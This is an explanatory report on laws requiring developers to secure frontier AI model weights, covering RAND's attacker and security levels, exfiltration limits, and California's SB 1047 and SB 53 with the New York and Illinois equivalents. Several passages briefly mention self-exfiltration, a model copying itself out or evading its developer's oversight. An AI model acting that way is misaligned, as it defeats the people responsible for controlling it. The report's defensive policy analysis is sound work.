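# Legal requirements to secure the weights of frontier AI models

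## What are model weights, and what does it take to protect them?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. EU texts call them parameters. The largest language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of weights or more. The weights are stored in very large files, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

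Legal requirements to secure weights apply to developers of frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. They cover unreleased weights, which the developer has not made available for public download, even if it sells the model as a service. Customers of such a service send text to the developer's machines and get text back, but don't receive the weights. California's legislature passed an early bill of this kind, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Since then, state laws, federal bills, procurement and export rules, and a European code of practice have addressed the same problem. Which requirements are sensible depends on how a thief might reach the weights and how much it costs to prevent the theft.

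### What a thief gains

The US research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. That money pays for computing power, and data and research cost extra. The weights are the product of all three. Someone who wants to rebuild the model needs all three again, while someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and enough computing power to run it. A thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

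The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs its own service can block requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but these controls work only on the developer's machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, has noted that when developers publish weights, users can run the model on their own computers without sharing data with the developer, which makes it harder for the developer to monitor misuse. The same is true of stolen weights. A stolen model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove that behavior with further training.

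A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot alter or recall stolen model weights, and the thief can easily copy them. Legal demands to take copies down can have some effect. NTIA points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is a company to receive the demand. Such demands help little if the thief is a government with its own data centres.

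Weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and lawmakers single them out from other secrets partly because they are also among the easier ones to protect. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many employees need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND report, describes how research techniques sit in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so that a glimpse of a screen can give one away. Weights are large and stored on servers, and most people who use them for their work don't need to read them in full.

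### Theft, misuse and tampering

Exfiltration is security specialists' term for the unauthorised copying of weights out of the developer's systems. It is often discussed alongside two other dangers, and the measures against them differ.

The first is misuse through the developer's own service. A criminal with an ordinary account may get a model to help with something it should refuse. A rival may go further and use distillation, which means putting a huge number of questions to a model and training its own model on the answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies accuse six China-based AI firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation imitates the model's abilities without taking the original weights, so better security for the stored weights does not prevent it. RAND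 nevertheless included distillation in its catalogue of attacks because it counted "mimicry" of weights as a risk, along with model extraction, in which an attacker works out some of the weights from the service's answers. A statute that mentions only unauthorised copying would not clearly cover distillation.

Attackers can also tamper with weights instead of stealing them. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* explains that altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong and, in extreme cases, dangerous. Good access control helps against both theft and tampering, while a limit on how much data may leave the system helps only against theft. RAND's study left out tampering and misuse of the service, so its levels of protection don't establish how secure a system is against either.

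### The public record of thefts

As of early October 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier developer's unreleased weights. The closest cases on record are the leaks of a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in January 2024. RAND pointed to press reports on both when it said it knew of one leak, or two on a looser count, that put a leading model permanently out of its developer's control. Neither leak involved a break-in to the developer's own servers. Meta had been giving its weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Protecting weights therefore also depends on the security of every organisation that holds a copy.

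The lack of confirmed thefts is little help in judging how likely theft is, because a competent intelligence service could have stolen weights without anyone finding out. RAND reported that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced attackers, often states, that enter a network and stay there) go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. Victims may also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Rule-makers therefore have to reason from attacks on other kinds of organisation.

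### How RAND catalogued the attacks

For their report, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31), including government security specialists, security staff and other senior people from frontier AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They also read academic papers, government guidance and reports of past breaches. From these sources, they listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if there was evidence that someone had actually used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

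| Category | Vectors | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using flaws in software to make a machine obey the attacker |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Stealing, guessing or tricking people out of passwords and permissions |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Breaking the encryption or login system itself |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a misconfigured server, a forgotten copy or a weaker way in |
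| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, extraction, distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, reading signals that equipment gives off, reaching machines that are off the network |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Coming in through a supplier's software, equipment or staff |
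| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job applicants |

Many of these attack vectors require little sophistication. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. It also describes the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a fix had been released. The vector most plainly relevant to weights is an additional, less secure copy. If a researcher copies the files to a convenient server for a week's experiments, an attacker can steal that copy without getting past the protections on the original. RAND concludes more generally that spending more on defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

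The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an average technology company with only common protections. The published scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions, not a calculated average. The experts mostly agreed about weaker attackers, but their views varied widely on the strongest attackers and on physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence. They agreed that the AI-specific vectors were uncertain and that insiders were a serious risk.

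### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, defined by the resources behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come to roughly this:

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget up to | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | None |
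| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, standard operation | 100 people of varied skills, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
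| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 covers both criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher. The researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has a badge and a login. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

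The top states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. These operations are cheap compared with what they might bring in. At ten million dollars, one costs about an eighth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, and the marginal cost to a state is probably lower, since it reuses tools and access it has already paid for.

### Five levels of security

Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can likely thwart an attacker of class OC3. RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures that experts thought were roughly the minimum for that level, including all the measures from the levels below. A measure against a particular attack usually first appears at the lowest level whose matching attackers could feasibly carry out the attack.

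A company reaches SL1 by using modern products sensibly. It encrypts the weights as best it can, restricts them to certain groups of employees and logs who opens them. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity. RAND considered this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 the company does the same things thoroughly. It keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops. A separate system guards the encryption keys, because anyone who gets a key can decrypt the files it protects, and employees prove who they are with a physical security key. The company tracks the copies on its network, and an accredited outside firm tries to break in before anyone declares the system secure. The experts largely agreed on these measures. RAND acknowledges that SL2 makes no attempt to stop insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

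Protecting weights starts to differ from ordinary corporate security at SL3. The weights are stored centrally in a few managed places, and researchers cannot freely make more copies. Fewer people are authorised to access the weights, and sensitive steps require the consent of more than one person. The company runs a standing insider-threat programme to detect and deter theft by employees, or by outsiders who bribe, coerce or impersonate them. It also hires an elite outside team to attack its defences, and that team must test what an insider could do.

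Even authorised people can no longer read the weight files directly, which may be the most important change at this level. RAND offers several ways for them to keep working. They can use approved software that runs the model and returns only its answers. They can run any code they like on a closed server that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely in a room where the computers have no outside connection and no electronic device may enter or leave. The approved software needs careful design, because even a function that returns only one weight per request would let an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly.

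SL4 is meant to defend against standard state operations, and at critical points it avoids relying on ordinary software and general-purpose hardware. Hardware must enforce the limit on outgoing data, because an intruder who controls a program can switch off a limit that exists only in software. The benchmark also adds confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the machine could then read them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses the weights inside a protected region of the processor, so that even the machine's administrator or the cloud company that owns it cannot read them. RAND's experts strongly agreed that this was the right next step for the industry, but RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production as of mid-2024. The company must also check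 the background of investors and others with influence over it, and give its security team enough authority to resist pressure from other departments.

SL5 centres on physical isolation. Apart from the copies that serve customers, the weights are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, under rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Guards supervise everyone who enters. The benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information, and eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.

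Experts agreed much less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's shortlist of urgent steps stays mostly at SL3. RAND urged developers to centralise copies of the weights, authorise fewer people, harden the interfaces and start insider-threat programmes, and it thought most of the steps on the list were feasible within about a year.

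### How long a theft takes

The size of a model's weights helps protect them, because large files take longer to copy out. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A fast data-centre connection carrying 10 gigabytes a second could send out the whole model in 200 seconds, possibly before staff had read an alert. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days.

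A thief may not need the full files. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits (half a byte). It adds that if a model consists of many semi-separate "expert" components, part of it, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous in itself. Either shortcut would considerably reduce the amount of data a thief must take from the same trillion-weight model. The last column uses a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as an example for a closed research server.

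| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabytes a second | At 1 megabyte a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, two bytes per weight | 2 terabytes | 200 seconds | 23 days | 570 years |
| Everything, half a byte per weight | 500 gigabytes | 50 seconds | 6 days | 143 years |
| A quarter, half a byte per weight | 125 gigabytes | 13 seconds | 35 hours | 36 years |

A limit on outgoing traffic helps because a theft that would take minutes must instead go unnoticed for days or years. It works even if nobody knows how the attacker got in, and it applies equally to an employee, a foreign intelligence service or the model itself (self-exfiltration). But the delay helps only if somebody is watching, and its length depends on how the limit is set. Another of RAND's examples gives each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. An intruder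 who took over all 50 accounts could still remove the 125 gigabytes in two and a half months.

The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, and others said it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. A hypothetical example suggests how both could have a point. Suppose a popular service sends its customers a million tokens of text a second, at about four bytes each. A thief who could hide stolen data in all of that 4 megabytes a second of legitimate traffic would have the 2 terabytes in under six days. But if the service runs on a thousand servers, each needs to send only 4 kilobytes a second, and a thief who controlled one server would need almost 16 years. The limit therefore protects much better against a thief who controls one server than against one who controls many.

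The limit does not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, and it does not protect a forgotten copy on a server where nobody applied it. It also does not prevent distillation, which uses only the answers that the service is meant to provide. Developers sometimes have to bypass the limit to move whole models between data centres, and RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve these transfers. The approach also depends on dangerous models being large, and RAND concedes that it may stop being workable if much smaller models acquire capabilities whose spread would be dangerous.

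### Four forms of legal duty

A legislature can require developers to take such precautions in four main ways, which differ in who chooses the measures and what counts as a breach. The example for each will be an engineer with direct read access who copies a model's weights and sells them.

A reasonableness standard requires the developer to protect the weights as well as is reasonable given the risk, without listing specific measures. A court or regulator will decide whether it was reasonable to let the engineer read the files directly, probably only after the theft. They may consider what other developers do, or guidance such as RAND's.

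Under a published-framework duty, the developer must write and publish its own account of how it secures the weights, and then follow it. Giving an employee direct read access to the weights would therefore break the law if the account promised that no employee would have it, but may otherwise be lawful.

The law can also state what the protection must achieve, for instance that no single employee can remove the weights, and list controls that would achieve it. An equivalence clause then lets the developer replace a listed control with another that meets the same objective. RAND's choice between approved software, a closed server and an isolated room is structured this way, since a security team can add alternatives or reject any it finds too weak. In the engineer's case, the dispute would be over whether the developer's substitute was equivalent.

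Enumerated controls are specific measures written into the rule, such as encryption of stored weights or background checks on staff. An inspector can verify them before a breach. But if the list omits limits on direct read access to the weights, a developer may comply fully and still have them stolen.

Real texts often mix these forms. RAND faced a similar choice when it designed its benchmarks. It saw that an organisation could follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive one could draw attention away from the organisation's particular needs towards a predefined list. RAND leaned towards the prescriptive approach but said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a legislature that copied the SL3 list into a statute would be using it in a way RAND had disclaimed.

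## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), legislators had amended it ten times by late August. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate agreed to the final text 30 to 9, according to FastDemocracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

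The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Only one clause dealt directly with the security of weights, but other parts of the bill would have affected what it required in practice.

### The security clause

Section 22603(a)(1) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled text that went to the governor, would have required a developer to implement "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" to prevent unauthorised access to the model, misuse of it, and unsafe modification of it after training. The protections had to be appropriate to the risks associated with the model, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The section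 set a reasonableness standard and did not list specific controls.

The clause would have required developers to guard against tampering as well as theft, because the bill's definition of modification includes removing a model's safeguards. The bill does not define "misuse", which might even include distillation. It is less clear whether the clause covers theft by an insider. An engineer whose job gives her access to the files does not obviously gain unauthorised access when she copies them to sell. The state would have had to argue that she exceeded her permission, or that selling the weights was misuse of the model.

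The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat is close to the usual one, but it specifies an adversary who can combine several methods, including cyberattacks, physical attacks and deception. The definition does not mention governments, so a rich criminal syndicate could meet it, as could a state running either a routine operation (RAND's OC4) or a top-priority one (OC5). The clause also covers "other sophisticated actors", so it would have mattered little whether a particular group met the definition.

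### Which models and which copies

The duty would have applied to models whose training both took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. Gemini Ultra's reported training cost was high enough, but in June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in *SB 1047* (2024) that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the required number of operations. On that estimate, the bill covered no existing model. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) would have taken on the duty itself if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them.

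From 2027, a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but not the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by then. If so, the agency could have narrowed the bill's coverage but not widened it, because models below the cost threshold would still have been exempt.

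Developers would have had to put the protections in place before they began to train a model. No weights exist at that point, but an intruder already inside the network can copy them as soon as training produces them. The protections would also have had to suit the model's risks, and nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer would therefore have had to estimate the risks first, and another clause would have required it to re-evaluate its protections every year.

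The duty would have covered the model and all "covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". Derivatives include unmodified copies, so the duty would have applied to a spare copy on a researcher's server. It probably would not have applied to a copy that a customer keeps on its own machines. The customer would have had no security duty, because the bill defines a developer as whoever trains the model. The Mistral leak apparently began with such a customer. A separate clause might have helped. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, which could include being careful about who receives a copy. A developer that published its weights would not control the copies that the public downloaded.

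### How a developer would have known what to do

The bill would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training and implement it as written. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would meet all its obligations under the bill, including the security clause, and be specific enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer was following it. A promise to restrict access appropriately would hardly have been specific enough, but a promise that no employee can read the weight files directly would have been. The developer had to publish the protocol but could black out passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, so the public might have learned little about how it guarded its weights. It had to show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

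Developers would have had to follow their own published protocols as well as meet the reasonableness standard. If a developer broke a commitment in its protocol, the attorney general could have pointed to a breach before any theft occurred. On matters the protocol left out, the two sides would have argued over what was reasonable.

A developer would have had to consider industry best practice and guidance from several bodies when meeting any of its duties. These bodies included the federal standards agency NIST and California's Government Operations Agency, which would have had to issue guidance every year from 2027. The California agency's guidance could have included more specific requirements under the security clause. But a developer that considered a recommendation and rejected it for good reasons would still have complied.

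From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance, with access to unredacted documents. If a developer's protocol was specific, an auditor could have checked its promises fairly mechanically. But two competent auditors could have disagreed about whether the protections were reasonable against a foreign intelligence service, because that is a matter of judgement. The Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027, a year after the audits began, to issue binding rules for them.

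### Reports and penalties

Developers would have had to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The definition of an incident included theft, inadvertent release and "escape" of the weights, so it would have covered self-exfiltration by a model. An event would have counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so a developer could have argued that the theft of a fairly harmless model did not need to be reported. The 72 hours would also never have started for a theft that nobody noticed, which RAND's experts thought was a common outcome of state attacks.

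The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could have sought the penalty only if the violation caused death, injury, damage to property or "theft or misappropriation of property", or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The text does not limit the quoted phrase to other people's property. On a literal reading, the attorney general could therefore have sought a penalty from a developer whose violation led to the theft of its own weights, even before anyone used the stolen model to do harm.

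A court could also have ordered a developer to fix weak security before any theft. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains that California courts grant such injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The loss of weights might well qualify, since nobody can take back stolen weights, but the attorney general would first have had to learn that the security was weak, most likely from the yearly audits.

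### Reasonable protections and reasonable care

Section 22606(b) sets out four factors for deciding whether a developer exercised "reasonable care":

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks of critical harm.

Several of the duties in SB 1047, including the duty to put safeguards on a model before release, use the phrase "reasonable care". The security clause instead requires reasonable protections.

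The difference could have mattered in court, because care is about how a developer behaves and protections are the measures themselves. A developer that wrote a thorough protocol, followed it and matched its competitors would do well on all four factors, so its lawyers would want the court to apply them after a theft. The attorney general could reply that the legislature had not extended the factors to the security clause, and that protections too weak for the risk are therefore unreasonable even if every competitor's are equally weak.

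The text gives the developer's position some support. The duty to take reasonable care over "other appropriate measures" comes at the end of a list that begins with the security clause, and the word "other" suggests that the legislature regarded security as part of reasonable care. A court might well have agreed and used the factors by analogy. If it had refused, the statute's list of factors would not have supported looking at competitors' practice, but that practice would still have been relevant because the bill required developers to consider industry best practice in everything they did under it.

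### A developer that stops criminals but not a state

Suppose a developer spends $300 million on computing power to train a model and protects the weights at about SL3, the level RAND matched to criminal syndicates and insiders. A syndicate tries for months to get in and fails. Then a foreign intelligence service compromises one of the developer's software suppliers, spends a year inside the network and copies the weights.

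The theft alone would not prove a violation, because reasonable protections can fail. A law-firm summary in Inside Global Tech paraphrased the clause as requiring protections "reasonably designed" to prevent unauthorised access, which emphasises the design over the outcome. Much would depend on how the developer had prepared for attacks by states. If it had decided that no company can stop a state and planned only for criminals, the attorney general would have a strong case, since the clause expressly includes advanced persistent threats. If it had studied state attacks, adopted the available SL4 measures and recorded why it could not yet adopt the others, it would probably have complied. A court would be unlikely to find a company unreasonable for lacking something it could not get, such as production-ready confidential computing in 2024.

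The hardest case would have been one where a developer rejected a feasible SL4 measure as too expensive or too disruptive to research. The bill contains no formula for weighing these burdens against risk. A court would have had to consider how dangerous the model was, and it might have demanded much stronger security for one that could help someone build a biological weapon.

If the developer lost, the penalty for a first violation would be at most $30 million, although the attorney general could also seek damages. The developer could argue that its failings did not cause the theft if the intelligence service would have defeated better protections too. This defence would be strongest in cases involving the most capable attackers, who worry security specialists most. The attorney general could instead try to show that the violation itself posed an imminent risk to public safety.

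### How the wording changed

The security clause and the provisions around it changed twice in the summer of 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the 5 June text with its own proposed changes marked.

| | Text of 5 June | Committee's proposal, 18 June | Enrolled text, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Protections appropriate to the risk | Same | "Reasonable" protections appropriate to the risk |
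| Theft, release or escape of weights | In the security clause | Only in the definition of an incident | Only in the definition of an incident |
| Models the developer certifies as not hazardous | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Official guidance | Developers must implement it | Developers must consider it | Developers must consider it |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Certificate of compliance needed from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

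The June changes made the duty wider and vaguer. They removed an exemption for developers that certified, before training, that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The committee saw little sense in asking developers to judge a model that did not exist yet. The committee also closed a loophole in the earlier text, which exempted "derivative" models from most duties and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer could have escaped those duties by copying the model to different hardware.

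But the same changes removed the passage that expressly required developers to prevent theft, inadvertent release and escape of the weights. The committee explained many of its amendments, but not this one. It may have thought the words redundant, since most thefts require unauthorised access. The words would still have been useful in less typical cases, such as an authorised engineer who sells the weights, an employee who publishes them by mistake or a model that copies itself out.

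The word "reasonable" was added to the security clause between the June proposal and the August text. Calvin's overview of the August amendments does not mention this addition. It concentrates on a related change elsewhere in the bill, which required developers only to take reasonable care, rather than to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The security clause already required protections appropriate to the risk, so the added word may not have lowered the standard much, but it did make it easier for a developer to argue that cost and feasibility count.

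### The debate

The public argument over SB 1047 was mostly about whether California should regulate frontier models at all. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI also claimed companies would leave the state. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's technology lead. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's construction. In a press release that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticise a single provision. Payment Expert (2024) reported that he also answered OpenAI's national security concerns by naming two of the bill's supporters, a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense.

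Supporters presented the security duty as only slightly new. Senator Scott Wiener's office noted that several large developers had already made voluntary commitments that included cybersecurity protections. Zvi, who supported the bill, listed protection against theft among a protocol's required contents and did not treat it as controversial. If developers were already keeping these commitments, the clause would have required little more of them. It would mainly have affected companies that fell behind and what the state could do about them.

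The developer Anthropic commented on the bill in more detail in two letters, neither of which objects to the security clause by name. In July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if it was substantially amended. It wanted companies to publish a protocol whose contents the state would neither prescribe nor enforce. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol was substandard and had materially contributed to the catastrophe. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to produce or follow a protocol or made false statements about it, or if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that followed a weak protocol could therefore have avoided any penalty when its weights were stolen, unless the theft created such a risk or led to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the state might be wrong about which measures work, because developers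 were still discovering them. That argument is weaker for securing weights than for testing models, because much of RAND's list is established security practice.

Two of Anthropic's smaller requests also concerned weights. At the time, the bill allowed a court to order a developer to delete a model's weights, and Anthropic proposed that the developer instead keep a minimal number of copies under high security. The August amendments dropped the explicit reference to deletion. Anthropic also asked for 15 days to report an incident, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with it, but the legislature kept the 72-hour deadline.

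In a second letter, to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It still worried that the bill allowed injunctions before any harm had occurred, and that auditors would have to measure compliance with terms as open-ended as "reasonable care". Auditors would have had the same difficulty with "reasonable" protections.

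### The veto

In the veto message that IAPP quotes, Newsom objected that the bill selected models without considering whether a system operates in high-risk environments, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He wrote that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performs them.

This objection applies poorly to the security of weights, though it is plausible against rules about how companies use AI. Even if a developer uses its model only to answer customers' questions about phone bills, a thief could use the weights for anything the model is able to do. Newsom did have a point about size, since it is only a rough guide to a model's abilities. The security clause partly allowed for this by requiring protections appropriate to the risk, so a large but harmless model would have needed less protection than a dangerous one.

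Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom convened a working group on frontier models the same month, according to Wiener's office, and Wiener later introduced another bill on the subject, SB 53.

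## What do the US state laws and federal bills since SB 1047 require?

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish an account of their own protections and follow it. They mention the security of weights but don't specify how strong that security must be. Two federal proposals from 2026 build on the same duty, and one of them could turn it into a minimum level of security that every covered developer must meet.

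### The wording on weights

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten topics. The seventh is the cybersecurity practices the developer will use to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the copy of the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The same words appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

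This wording fits the theft of weights better than SB 1047's did. It refers to unauthorised transfer and internal parties, so it clearly covers an engineer who sells files she has permission to open. "Modification" covers tampering. The wording does not cover distillation, because no weights are transferred. It is less clear whether it covers self-exfiltration, since a model is not obviously a "party", but each list also includes the risk from a model that gets around its developer's oversight.

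New York's law is slightly stricter about what the framework must contain. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. A few paragraphs of principle might be enough in those two states, but New York would have a better case against a vague framework.

The duty applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A new company that has raised billions from investors but sells little would therefore not need a framework, even if its weights were as dangerous as a large developer's. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The penalties in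 the California and New York laws apply only to large developers. Customers that hold a copy of the weights have no duty, as under SB 1047.

### How the duty works

The developer decides how to protect its weights, but it must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing those protections, and review it at least once a year. California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer publishes no adequate framework, fails to follow the one it published, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

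A developer that lets its engineers read the weight files directly breaks the law if its framework promises that no employee can. It probably complies if the framework promises only to restrict access according to business need, even if an engineer later sells the weights. Requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish therefore gives their lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Customers and investors may push for more specific promises, but they often won't be able to tell whether the promises are good.

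SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their framework to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity. This is sensible, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help an attacker. The developer has to explain the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the full protocol on request. SB 53 doesn't, so the attorney general would have to rely on general investigative powers or on a tip from inside the company. SB 53 makes tips more likely by protecting employees who manage the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the law and report it to the attorney general. A security engineer who knew that her company was ignoring its own framework would probably qualify.

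A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws prohibits a change that weakens security. For example, a developer that had promised to require two people's consent for every transfer of weights could drop the promise because it slowed research too much, and publish that justification a month later. It is unclear whether the old promise would bind the developer until then.

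### Whether the states set a minimum

None of the three laws sets a substantive minimum for weight security. Each defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and catastrophic risk includes risk from how a developer stores its models. The attorney general could therefore argue that a document that leaves dangerous weights unprotected does not qualify as a framework. That argument might succeed against a nearly empty document, but it would not give a court any basis for requiring encryption or the measures in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

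The laws also require the framework to cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. A developer could comply by explaining that it follows some standards and not others. The legislative findings in SB 53 mention developers "taking due care", but findings do not create duties. A company that protected its weights only at about SL1 would therefore probably comply with all three laws if it described its protections honestly and did what it described. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that such weak protections were unreasonable.

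SB 53 is close to Anthropic's July 2024 proposal that companies publish protocols whose contents the state would not prescribe. The legislature's own reason, given in the findings, was that the major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. On this view, the law mainly makes existing promises enforceable, so that a company cannot quietly abandon them when competition gets harder, and it has less effect on a company that never promised much.

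| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; university research is exempt | Same as California |
| What it covers on weights | Practices to prevent "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | Same words, but the description must be "in detail" | Same words as California |
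| Must a developer report a theft that injures nobody? | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reportable incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None in the statute | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

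Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, is the source for the Illinois penalties and the act's effective date. The three lists of topics match, so a developer can write one framework for all three states. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as a common state-level model of regulation.

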